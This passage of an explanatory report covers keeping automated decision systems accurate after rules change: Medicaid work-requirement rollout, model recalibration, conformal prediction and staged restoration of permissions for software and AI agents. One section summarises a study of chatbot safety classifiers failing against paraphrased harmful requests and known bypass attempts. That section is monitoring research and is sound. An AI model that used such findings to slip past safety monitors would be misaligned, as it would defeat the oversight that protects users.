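Consultants and advocates told Pradhan and Liss that the states would have to scrap months of preparation. One reason was a narrower definition of "medically frail" people, whom the law exempts. In a June analysis, CBPP warned that states would have to rework their systems and might no longer be able to identify exempt people automatically. Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations* (2026) gives an estimated average cost of $15 million per state. To help, CMS (2026) announced $200 million in grants and more than $600 million in support from technology suppliers.

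The definition then changed again. HIVMA's *Medicaid work requirements* (2026), a guide for clinicians who treat HIV, explains that the June rule exempted people only if their condition significantly impaired them. On 29 October a federal court set that test aside nationwide. Some states may still apply the test because they had been preparing their systems for it. Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026) reports that the administration plans to appeal, so the states may have to switch back. A statistical alarm would reveal the outdated test only if the people who check the decisions know about the ruling.

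Nebraska had started early, on 1 May. Inquisitr gives preliminary figures for people whose coverage came up for renewal in July and August. More than nine in ten of those subject to the requirement qualified. Of the 533 denied continued coverage, 43 (8%) had failed the requirement itself, and most of the others lost coverage because of paperwork. The figures don't show how many of these people were still eligible, but the head of an association of Nebraska health centres thought some probably were.

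In October, five governors asked HHS for more time to implement Medicaid work requirements because they didn't think states could meet the January deadline and still protect beneficiaries (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Governors ask HHS for more time to implement Medicaid work requirements*). CMS responded on 13 November with a letter to state Medicaid directors, listed on Medicaid.gov's *Community Engagement* page as "Optional Hold Harmless Period for Community Engagement Implementation". States that take up the option must still assess whether each person meets the requirement, but until 30 June 2027 they will not refuse or end coverage solely because someone doesn't meet it.

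This cut in permissions is narrow. A state's software can still approve people and refuse them for other reasons, such as too high an income, but it runs in shadow mode for refusals based only on the work requirement. The software has to record every reason for a refusal, because the state can't tell whom the option protects if only the final result is stored.

CBPP's *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement* adds that the option covers renewals begun by 30 June, including those decided after that date. States that adopt it face no penalties for work-requirement errors during the period. CBPP urges them to protect people who never return the forms as well as those who do.

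Six months of shadow decisions won't by themselves show whether a system is accurate. Nebraska's figures suggest that many people marked noncompliant will just have incomplete paperwork. People who know they can't lose coverage may also be less likely to answer letters, which would make noncompliance look more common than it is. To find the true error rate, a state should contact a random sample of the people its system would have dropped and check whether they qualified.

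CMS advises states to test the whole process, including how systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information, and to use data they already hold before asking people for documents. Less automation is not necessarily safer. If a state stopped matching wage records automatically and sent everyone a form instead, more eligible people would probably lose coverage once enforcement began.

States have until 11 December 2026 to tell CMS whether they will use the option. On 20 November, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026) reported that four states, including Connecticut and California, planned to use it. A few days later, ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) put the number at about a dozen and reported that Iowa, which planned to start on 1 December, would not use it. California's health care department,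 DHCS (2026), says it must submit a mitigation plan for CMS to approve and intends to prevent the denials with an automated process.

CBPP mainly objects that people will still receive questions and notices about a requirement that can't yet end their coverage. Many states won't have time to rewrite the notices, so some letters will wrongly suggest that people are about to lose coverage, and those people may not apply or renew. CBPP suggests a cover sheet as a stopgap but would prefer a full delay or repeal. Supporters of the requirement see a different drawback, since the option lets people who don't meet it keep their benefits for up to six months longer.

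Experience with food assistance supports the case for a delay. The same law tightened an existing work requirement in SNAP, the federal programme that helps people buy groceries. ABC News reports that participation fell by 14% nationally between June 2025 and August 2026, but by about half in Arizona, where officials blamed the state's trouble implementing the new requirements. The figures don't show how much of the decline came from software faults, staff shortages or people no longer qualifying. Still, Arizona's much larger fall suggests that many eligible people lost help.

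### When the law requires suspension

The Medicaid option is voluntary, but European Union law can require suspension. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to monitor how it operates. If they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

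The duty would not cover every outdated system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so a European counterpart of the Medicaid systems could fall under it. The list doesn't mention tax deductions, and software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The type of error also matters, because wrongly ending someone's health coverage may endanger a fundamental right, while wrongly approving a deduction mainly costs the treasury money.

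The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the obligations for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. An organisation should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, because guides written before the proposal list only the original date.

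## Repair the model and recalibrate its probabilities

While examiners decide the claims between 3,000 and 5,000, the tax office can repair the software. The repair should change only the parts that the new rule made wrong. A programmer can lower a cap written into the software in minutes, whereas retraining a model requires labelled cases, tests and approval, and may worsen predictions that were still accurate.

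### Match the repair to the change

| What changed | Repair | Right answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| A figure in a written rule | Edit the rule and keep the old version | A few boundary tests |
| The definition behind the labels | Relabel past cases, then retrain | None, if a program can apply the new rule |
| The code for an input | Translate the code, or drop the input and retrain | The old labels still serve |
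| People's behaviour, with no new text | Retrain on a recent window | Many recent cases |
| Only how common invalid claims are | Recalibrate | Tens to hundreds of invalid claims |
| Conditions, for a few days or weeks | Keep the model and use a fallback | None |

If a written rule checks the amount, the model only has to judge whether the expense qualifies and whether the paperwork is in order. The model then won't need retraining the next time the cap changes.

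Dropping an input can worsen a model's performance while that input is still reliable. In the Boston sepsis data, the neural network without diagnosis codes held up better after the switch to ICD-10 but did slightly worse in the years when the old codes were in use.

*Learning from drops*, a review of prediction models in cancer research, advises matching the extent of an update to the type of deterioration and the amount of new data. A model that still ranks cases well but gives probabilities that are consistently too high or too low may need only recalibration. A model whose inputs now relate differently to the outcome needs new estimates of their effects.

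A larger update can be worse than a small one. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tested quarterly updates over six years to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter added about 456 new patients, of whom 60 died. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

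| Quarterly update | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Shift all predictions up or down | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Shift and stretch them | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Refit on the newest quarter | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 |

Sixty deaths were enough to estimate one or two parameters but not fifteen. Refitting matched the simpler updates only when it could use two years of patient data. Updating can also do harm when nothing has changed. In a simulation with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method left the model worse calibrated than not updating.

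### How much old data to use

Suppose the office retrains at the end of January on its check sample of 100 claims a month. A twelve-month window contains 144 claims between the two caps. Examiners approved the 132 from last year and refused the 12 from January, so the model learns that a claim for 4,000 has a 92% chance of being valid. It would rate such a claim as more likely invalid than valid only after seven months under the new cap. A one-month window has no outdated labels, but it contains only about nine invalid claims from outside the band and one home-office claim, too few for the model to learn anything besides the new cap.

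The office can avoid the dilemma of choosing a window by relabelling the 132 old claims under the new rule, unless it has no text from which to relabel them.

The best retraining window depends on the speed of change. Baier (2021), in *Concept Drift Handling in Information Systems*, predicted delivery times for 70,774 purchase orders at a German company. Without updates, the model was right 54.0% of the time. With small continual updates and full retraining after each alarm, accuracy reached 70.1% with retraining batches of 500 orders and 68.4% with batches of 5,000. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* settled on the latest 2,000 patients for a model of COVID-19 deaths, because smaller windows held too few cases and larger ones were slow to reflect changes in the pandemic.

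Baier also compared retraining on the orders just before an alarm with waiting for new ones. The orders before the alarm worked slightly better, probably because alarms come late and those orders already follow the new pattern. This result doesn't apply to the tax office, because its alarm comes after about 30 checked claims in January, so 470 of the last 500 checks would still reflect the old cap. When the office knows the effective date, it should split the data at that date, not at the alarm.

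### Retraining takes time

Most experiments assume a new model is ready as soon as drift is detected. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, tested a more realistic schedule with the bank BGL BNP Paribas. The correct label for a transaction took 10 days to arrive, and a new model needed another 28 days of checks before it could go live.

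The data were 1,093,587 transactions from a 5.6-year period, each of which the model had to accept or refuse. The researchers could not use the bank's live model, so they built a similar one, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on 400,000 transactions and compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining whenever one of 15 drift detectors raised an alarm. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions no better than chance.

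The best schedule scored 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. A difference of 0.01 corresponded to about 3,000 transactions, so this gap amounts to more than 1,000. The loss is large relative to what retraining can achieve. Ignoring the delays overstated by up to 40% how well the detectors could offset drift. The delays also changed the ranking of the detectors, so a bank that tests them without delays could choose the wrong one.

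Carefully tuning the first model mattered more than either, raising the MCC by about 0.02. Tuning again at each retraining added nothing. Training on the latest 400,000 transactions gave better results on average than training on the latest 50,000 or the whole history.

With delays of the same length, none of the retraining schedules beat the original model on a public dataset of electricity prices, presumably because each new model was out of date before it went live. When Simonetto and colleagues cut the total delay from 38 days to 10, retraining helped, but only when they did it 12 or more times.

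If the old cap stayed in the tax office's software for 38 days, it would add about 1,500 wrong approvals. Permissions therefore have to stay reduced until the repaired version is live.

### Temporary disruptions and old tax years

A model retrained during a disruption learns conditions that are about to end. Baier studied hourly demand for New York taxis, which a blizzard in January 2015 reduced almost to zero overnight. Baier kept two models instead of retraining after each shock: a neural network that had learned the usual daily and weekly patterns, and a model that repeated the last hour's demand. The software used whichever had made smaller errors in the past six hours.

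It switched to the simple model for only 706 of 56,951 hours, including 22 hours on the day Hurricane Sandy struck. Switching reduced the typical error by 8.4% in those hours, but by only 0.2% over the whole period. Afterwards the neural network was put back into use undamaged. If a branch's scanner breaks, the tax office could similarly send that branch's claims to examiners for two weeks and leave those weeks out of the training data.

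Old rules can also come back, as the $10,000 US cap on state and local tax deductions will in 2030. The tax office still needs last year's cap for late claims, and may have to explain an old decision when someone appeals.

It should therefore keep the rule, the model, the code tables, the approval threshold and any recalibration together in each version. Nobody would have tested December's model with January's recalibration. The tax year on the claim should determine which version applies, as it determines the cap.

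### Recalibrate step by step

From here on, a *score* is the software's probability that a claim is invalid. Suppose that 2% of claims for training courses used to be invalid, and the office suspects that the share has risen. It checks 1,000 of these claims, which takes about 167 hours, and groups them by score in a *reliability table*:

| Score | Claims checked | Average score | Found invalid | Share invalid |
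|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 920 | 0.01 | 27 | 3% |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 50 | 0.10 | 13 | 26% |
| Above 0.20 | 30 | 0.40 | 20 | 67% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.026 | 60 | 6% |

In a calibrated system, the third and fifth columns would match. Here the scores are too low in every row, so one correction may fix them all.

**Intercept correction** adds the same constant b to the log odds of every score p:

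ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The office chooses b so that the average corrected score equals the observed 6%. Here b is about 1.1, which multiplies all the odds by about 3. Even with 60 invalid claims, the 95% range for that multiplier is 2.3 to 4.1.

**Platt scaling**, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits two numbers, A and B, to the model's raw output f:

P(invalid) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

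If f is the log odds, the intercept correction is the special case A = −1. Fitting A as well lets the method correct scores that are too extreme or too cautious, in addition to scores that are too low. The method assumes an S-shaped curve, and *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) warns that the result can be biased if the true relation has another shape.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. For example, six checked claims sorted from lowest to highest score might have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means invalid. The third label is higher than the fourth, so the method replaces both with their average, which gives 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. With more data, these steps can follow almost any rising curve.

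The office must fit the correction on claims left out of the model's training, whichever method it uses, because scores on the training claims make the model look better than it is.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eight problems, using 32 to 8,192 calibration cases. Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 2,000 cases, where isotonic regression tended to fit noise in the data. With the largest sets, calibrating with either method mattered much more than which one was used.

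When invalid claims are rare, the number found matters more than the total number checked. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* found that checking a model's calibration took 42 to 430 events (here, invalid claims), depending on the precision required, and gives 100 as the usual advice. Finding 100 invalid claims means checking about 1,700 claims if 6% are invalid, or 5,000 if 2% are. The office has enough checked claims for an intercept correction for training courses, but would need several times as many to justify isotonic regression.

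### When invalid claims become more common

If the new invalid claims look just like the old ones, the office can calculate the correction from the two shares alone. This is label shift. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is invalid are the prior odds multiplied by a measure of how much more typical its facts are of invalid claims than of valid ones. Label shift changes only the prior odds:

multiplier = (0.06 / 0.94) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 3.13

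A score of 0.10 has odds of 0.111. Multiplying the odds by 3.13 gives 0.348, so the corrected score is 0.348 / 1.348, or about 0.26. That matches the middle row of the reliability table.

The office can estimate the new share of invalid claims without checking any claims. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a procedure that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. The procedure corrects every score for an assumed share of invalid claims, takes the average corrected score as the next assumed share, and repeats until the share stops changing. With the scores in the table, the estimate rises from 2% to 2.6%, then 3.3%, and settles at about 6.6%, close to what the examiners found. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the procedure depends on a fully calibrated and reasonably accurate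 model.

Lipton and colleagues' method works even with uncalibrated scores. Suppose the software flags 75% of invalid claims and 1% of valid ones. If it now flags 5.44% of all claims, the invalid share must be (5.44 − 1) / (75 − 1), or 6%.

### Why this fails for the new cap

When the cap fell, all 1,200 claims in the band were invalid, as were a tenth of the other 8,800. This raised the overall share of invalid claims from 10% to about 20.8%, and the same formula gives a multiplier of 2.36.

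| Claim | Old score | "Corrected" score | Right score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000, well documented | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 800, well documented | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 800, doubtful receipts | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The correction barely changes the software's estimate for the claim that is now invalid, and it raises the estimated probability that small claims are invalid, even though nothing about them has changed. The methods that don't need checked claims would still estimate the share at 10%, because January's scores match December's.

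Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't solve this either. They use only the score, so two claims with a score of 0.02 always get the same corrected score, whatever their amounts. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* makes the general point that simple recalibration works poorly when an input's effect has changed, and that individual effects may then need to be re-estimated. It would be easier for the office to apply the new cap as a written rule and calibrate scores only for the claims that pass.

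### Prediction sets

Even with calibrated scores, the office must decide which claims are too uncertain to automate. *Conformal prediction* does this by giving each claim a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It ranks cases by how strange they are, and earlier sections used the same ranking to test for change.

The office takes 99 checked claims and gives each a strangeness score of 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the right answer. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these scores. Suppose it is 0.60. The set for a new claim then contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.40:

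- 98% valid gives the set {valid}, and the software decides.
- 55% valid gives {valid, invalid}, and an examiner decides.

With a more accurate model, the threshold might be 0.15, and a claim with a 70% chance of being valid would get an empty set. An examiner should decide that claim too.

The 90% coverage holds if old and new claims are exchangeable. After the cap falls, a claim for 4,000 still gets the prediction set {valid}, and overall coverage drops to about 79%.

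*Adaptive conformal inference* (ACI) adjusts the threshold as results arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target miss rate α with a working value that changes after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the step size. With a target miss rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level when 10% of the sets miss.

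In the main experiment, the method predicted the daily volatility of share prices. The intervals for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis without the adjustment, but with it, coverage over two-year periods stayed about as close to 90% as random variation would allow.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change, but it covers only the long-run average. After T cases, the average miss rate is within

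(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

of the target. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, this equals 91/T. After 100 checked claims the bound is 0.91, which excludes almost nothing. To bring it down to one percentage point, the office would need 9,100 checked claims, or more than seven years of its monthly sample. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is nearly tight for the worst case just after the start, so better mathematics would not rescue it. A larger γ shortens the wait but makes the sets swing between too small and too large.

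The average also doesn't protect any particular group. Claims between the caps are 12% of the total, so ACI could wrongly approve five-sixths of them indefinitely and still meet a 10% target if it covered every other claim. To cover even the remaining sixth, it must include an answer to which the software assigns a probability of only 2%. At that threshold, many ordinary claims for 800 also get both answers and go to an examiner. Home-office claims are only 1% of the total, so ACI need not react to them at all.

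### Later versions of the method

Researchers have addressed several of these weaknesses:

- **Step size.** *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes DtACI, which runs ACI with several values of γ at once and gives more weight to those that have recently done best.
- **Oversized sets.** In simulations of an abrupt shift, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that ACI and DtACI restored coverage mainly by enlarging every set. Its own method, which relies more on similar past cases, did so with much smaller sets.
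- **Groups.** *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) offers a coverage guarantee for each group. Someone still has to name the groups in advance.
- **Partial checking.** If the office checks each claim with probability p, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) divides γ by p to make up for the missing results. The office checks 1% of claims, so γ = 0.01 would become a step of 1, and a single miss would lower αₜ by 0.9. It would need a γ of about 0.0001.
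- **Late answers.** *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that delays can make the method overshoot, because it issues several more sets before it sees the effect of its last adjustment.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that any method that holds average coverage as tightly as ACI does must be less steady from case to case, even when nothing has changed. If the permitted gap between average and target coverage shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can avoid this unsteadiness and match ordinary conformal prediction's rate of error. Shrinking ACI's steps over time makes it steadier but would also slow its reaction to the next new cap, so the office would have to reset the steps on each effective date.

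Prediction sets are useful to the tax office for claims that the written cap allows, where the difficulty is uncertainty about receipts and types of expense. They are a poor way to learn the cap itself, which the legislature has published.

### Adapting safety classifiers

Companies that run chatbots use *safety classifiers*, models that label users' messages as harmful or harmless, but people keep finding new ways to word harmful requests. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect such changes and whether conformal sets could then adapt without new labels.

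The detection experiment tested every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes, with 20 random repetitions of each, for a total of 800 runs. Each run began with 500 harmless messages and continued with 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. A KS test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first scores.

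The monitor succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%), meaning it raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without the change. With the smaller window, it took about 40 messages on average to raise the alarm. But the changed messages were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so the scores would have moved even if the classifiers had made no mistakes. The result therefore measures how fast the monitor detects a different mix of messages, not a loss of accuracy. On a more varied stream of harmless messages, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

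For the repair, Leong reweighted the old calibration cases towards those that resembled the new messages. The target was 90% coverage. These are the results for paraphrased requests:

| Classifier | Before the change | After it | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

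Reweighting had almost no effect on three of the four classifiers, and no error message appeared. The method relies on a second model that estimates how closely each old case resembles the new ones. These classifiers describe a message with 768 to 4,096 numbers, which gave the second model enough detail to separate old cases from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every old case the same minimum weight, which has the same effect as not reweighting.

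Compressing each description to 32 numbers raised coverage on the collection of known attacks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this on the other kinds of change, or measure how many messages the larger sets would send to a person. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the recovery figures also reflect changes in both the wording and the right answers.

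An office that tries reweighting should check the weights before relying on the result. If they are all equal, reweighting has changed nothing. Even good weights would help the tax office only with a change in the mix of claims, not with a lower cap.

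## Restore permissions in steps as evidence accumulates

The tax office's repaired software now passes its boundary tests, but examiners still decide every claim between 3,000 and 5,000. The office can return these claims to the software in four steps. It should write down the requirements for every step before starting the first one, because a requirement chosen afterwards is likely to be one the software has already met.

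| Step | What the software does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records its decision while examiners decide without seeing it | 236 checked claims with at most one error |
| Approval by a person | Drafts decisions for examiners to confirm | Two weeks without faults in letters or payments; examiners catch all 20 planted errors |
| Limited automatic decisions | Decides a random half of the claims, with a delay before money or letters go out | Another 236 checked claims with at most one error |
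| Full permission | Decides all the claims | The monthly check sample continues |

Collecting shadow-mode evidence takes little extra work because examiners already decide these claims, about 40 a day. A second examiner should settle each disagreement between the software and the first examiner, or the first examiner's mistakes will count against the software.

Once examiners see the drafts, their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, so the second step mainly tests what shadow mode leaves out, such as whether the right letter reaches the claimant. Shajari similarly argues that a trading agent's success with pretend money supports conclusions about its strategy but can't fully show what happens when real orders move the market. The third step limits how many claims a mistake can affect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*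 (2026) calls the same idea "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars. A staged launch limits the early risk while safe driving provides evidence for the later stages.

Published designs use similar steps with different conditions. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) promotes an AI agent's skill if people correct it less often than they did three evaluation periods earlier, the correction rate is below a limit, and a person approves. Taken literally, the first condition blocks a skill that needed no corrections in either period, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. *HAIF* (2026) recommends at least 3, 5 and then 8 work cycles at successive levels, along with a low error rate. But a minimum number of cycles may include too few cases to show that the error rate is low. If the office checks 1% of its claims, eight months of checks would cover about eight home-office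 claims, and eight correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of 31%.

### How many claims to check

If the software's error rate is θ and the checks are independent, the chance of finding no error in n claims is (1 − θ)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2%, this chance first drops below 5% at 149 claims:

0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.049

So 149 checked claims without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 2%. If the office allows one error, it needs 236 claims:

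0.98²³⁶ + 236 × 0.02 × 0.98²³⁵ = 0.049

For a limit of 0.5%, it needs 598 claims without an error, or about 100 hours of checking at ten minutes each.

These tests rarely pass bad software, but they also fail a lot of good software. All four tests in the table use the 2% limit:

| Claims checked | Errors allowed | Hours | Passes if the true rate is 1% | Passes if it is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
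| 149 | 0 | 25 | 22% | 74% |
| 236 | 1 | 39 | 32% | 92% |
| 313 | 2 | 52 | 39% | 97% |
| 969 | 12 | 162 | 82% | Over 99% |

Software with half the permitted error rate fails the smallest test 78% of the time, so the right test depends on the error rate the office expects. For claims between the caps, that rate might be 0.2% because a written rule now checks the amount, and testing 236 claims is enough. For claims that depend on receipts, the old software had an error rate of about 2%. If the repair only restores that level, the software will fail any of these tests about 95% of the time. The office could set a limit of 4% for those claims and check about 480, allowing up to 12 errors. Software with a 2% error rate would pass that test about 82% of the time.

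The limit is a policy choice, and some auditors accept a looser one. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general of the American housing department, treats an exception rate of 5–10% as tolerable. An auditor needs 45 cases without an exception to show with 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%.

An office that finds one error in 149 claims can't conclude that the error rate is at most 2%. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* puts the upper limit for one error in 150 at 3.2%. If the office continues to 236 claims and applies the one-error test, software with a 2% error rate gets a second chance to pass, which raises its pass rate to 7.5%. A third chance at 313 claims raises it to 9.3%.

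### Fixed samples and sequential tests

A sequential test avoids this problem. The office can reverse the bet it used to detect the rule change and gather evidence that the error rate is 1% rather than 2%. Each checked claim then multiplies the evidence:

right decision: 0.99 / 0.98 ≈ 1.01

wrong decision: 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5

The office moves the software up a step if the evidence reaches 20 and sends it back for repair if the evidence falls to 0.2. Software with a 2% error rate then passes at most 5% of the time, and software with a 1% rate goes back for repair at most 20% of the time. The fixed test that comes closest to these limits needs 969 claims. The sequential test needs roughly 700 on average if the true rate is 1% and about 75 if it is 5%. If the software makes no errors, the test ends after 296 claims.

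*AgentAssay* (2026) gives a similar comparison for AI agents. To tell a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, a fixed test needs about 109 trials, while a sequential test averages about 52 if the agent is still at 90%. However, a sequential test has no fixed end, so an unlucky run can take longer than the fixed test, which makes it harder to plan examiners' time.

### Which claims to check

The checked claims have to fall under the new rule. If 40% of January's claims concern the old tax year, the office has to go through about 248 claims to find 149 from the new year.

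A good record under the old rule adds little to evidence gathered under the new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how far a self-driving car's record in one area supports its use in another. After 200 failure-free trials in the new area, confidence in the car's safety is 0.844 with no earlier record and only about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free trials from the old area. More old trials barely raise it. The calculation also assumes the car will probably do no worse in the new area. The same assumption would be wrong for a claim of 4,000 after the cap falls.

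A random sample of all claims would also include too few of the claims that matter most, those between the caps. Only about 18 of 149 claims would fall in that range, and even if the software decided all 18 correctly, its error rate there could still be 15%. Suppose it wrongly refuses one in ten late claims in that range because it applies the new cap to the old year. That would affect 48 people a month, but about half of all random samples of 149 claims would include none of these errors.

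The office should therefore test each group and restore its permissions separately. January has about 720 new-year claims and 480 late claims between the caps, so 236 checks take about 10 days for the first group and 15 for the second. There are only 100 home-office claims a month, so the same test would take more than two months even if examiners checked every one.

An error rate also counts every mistake equally. A 2% rate is worse if the errors fall on the largest claims, or on people who can't wait for an appeal. Financial auditors often examine every item above a certain value and sample the rest. The tax office could likewise review all the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and sample the others.

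### Quick withdrawal and slow return

Most of these designs withdraw permission much faster than they restore it. *HAIF* lets any team member lower a system's level without formal approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for repairing computer networks, automatically lowers the agent's level after too many failures of one kind, but only for that kind.

How slowly the office should restore permissions depends on how much worse a wrong restoration is than a needless delay. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines L as the loss from deploying an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and recommends deployment once the odds that the system is unsafe fall to 1/L. Suppose the office initially thinks its software is equally likely to have a 2% error rate or to make no errors. Each correct decision multiplies the odds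 of the 2% rate by 0.98, so the odds fall to 1/20 after 149 correct decisions. The usual 95% standard therefore suits an office that considers a wrong restoration about 20 times as bad as a needless delay. If it is 100 times as bad, the office needs 228 correct decisions, and if it is 5 times as bad, 80 are enough.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested an asymmetric rule in a simulation. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) calculates a readiness score for an AI agent at each interval:

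readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The readiness score corresponds to one of six permission levels. If readiness drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, TRAP immediately lowers the agent to the level its score supports. To go up one level, the agent needs three readings in a row at least 0.05 above the next boundary. The researchers compared this with a symmetric rule that requires three readings in either direction. In each of the 100 simulated runs, a decline occurred at interval 40 and a recovery began at interval 60.

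| Average result | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals before the first cut, sudden decline | 0 | 2 |
| Intervals from the start of recovery to the first increase | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Share of increases during recovery with trust below 0.60 | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| Intervals out of 20 with too much permission, sudden decline | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| The same, with the decline spread over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

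TRAP is designed to restore permission cautiously, but its first increase came earlier than the symmetric rule's in 34 runs and at the same time in 65. Both rules use the same test for an increase, so the difference probably comes from the level at which each starts. The symmetric rule lowers a level only when readiness is clearly below that level's boundary, so it sometimes stops one level higher than TRAP and has to meet a higher standard for its next increase. An earlier first increase doesn't show that an agent regains full permission earlier.

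TRAP's early increases also came while trust was still rising, which explains why more of them fell below the threshold of 0.60. The researchers chose that threshold for the evaluation, so it doesn't mark a level known to be dangerous. Still, a rule based on a combined score can restore permission while one important part of the score is low. The tax office should require each group of claims to pass on its own.

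The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness. TRAP reacts to the speed of a decline, so a slow decline never triggers a cut, however far readiness falls. If the office's error rate rose from 2% to 8% over a year, a rule that looked only for sudden jumps could miss it, so the office also needs a fixed limit. All these results come from artificial signals and involve no real agent.

*GATE-DT* (Rajankar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for online shops that gives agents four levels of permission, from suspended to acting alone within set limits. It cuts permission at once and restores it one level at a time, after sustained good evidence and once the original fault is gone. In a simulation with several simultaneous disruptions, the design reduced the share of agents' completed actions that were unsafe from 8.8% to 1.9%. It also held up 4.1% of legitimate actions, compared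 with 0.9% without it.

The ladder contributed little to this improvement. With permission fixed at the highest level and all other safeguards in place, the unsafe share was 2.5%. Removing the check for outdated data raised it to 7.8%. The researchers did not test whether restoring one level at a time works better than returning directly to the highest level, so their results support checking each action more strongly than restoring permission slowly.

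### What slow restoration costs

Manual review takes up examiners' time and can produce more wrong decisions than automation would. If examiners err on 3% of the 1,200 monthly claims between the caps and the repaired software would err on 1%, each month of delay adds 24 mistakes. The office should also measure its examiners' error rate by having a second examiner decide some of the same claims.

Human approval can also worsen the results of accurate software. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on reasoning puzzles, with and without an AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, they accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. If examiners treated 1,200 drafts with a 1% error rate in the same way, they would correct two of the 12 errors and spoil 188 of the 1,188 correct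 drafts. At those rates, review helps only if the software is wrong at least about half the time.

Trained examiners should do far better than these participants, who solved only 24.6% of the puzzles without help. But for any reviewer, a small tendency to overrule correct drafts matters more as the software improves.

Slow restoration is easier to justify where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks with reversible results, and permissions that vary with risk for work such as healthcare. The tax office could restore permissions quickly for claims of 800, because it can recover a wrong payment later.

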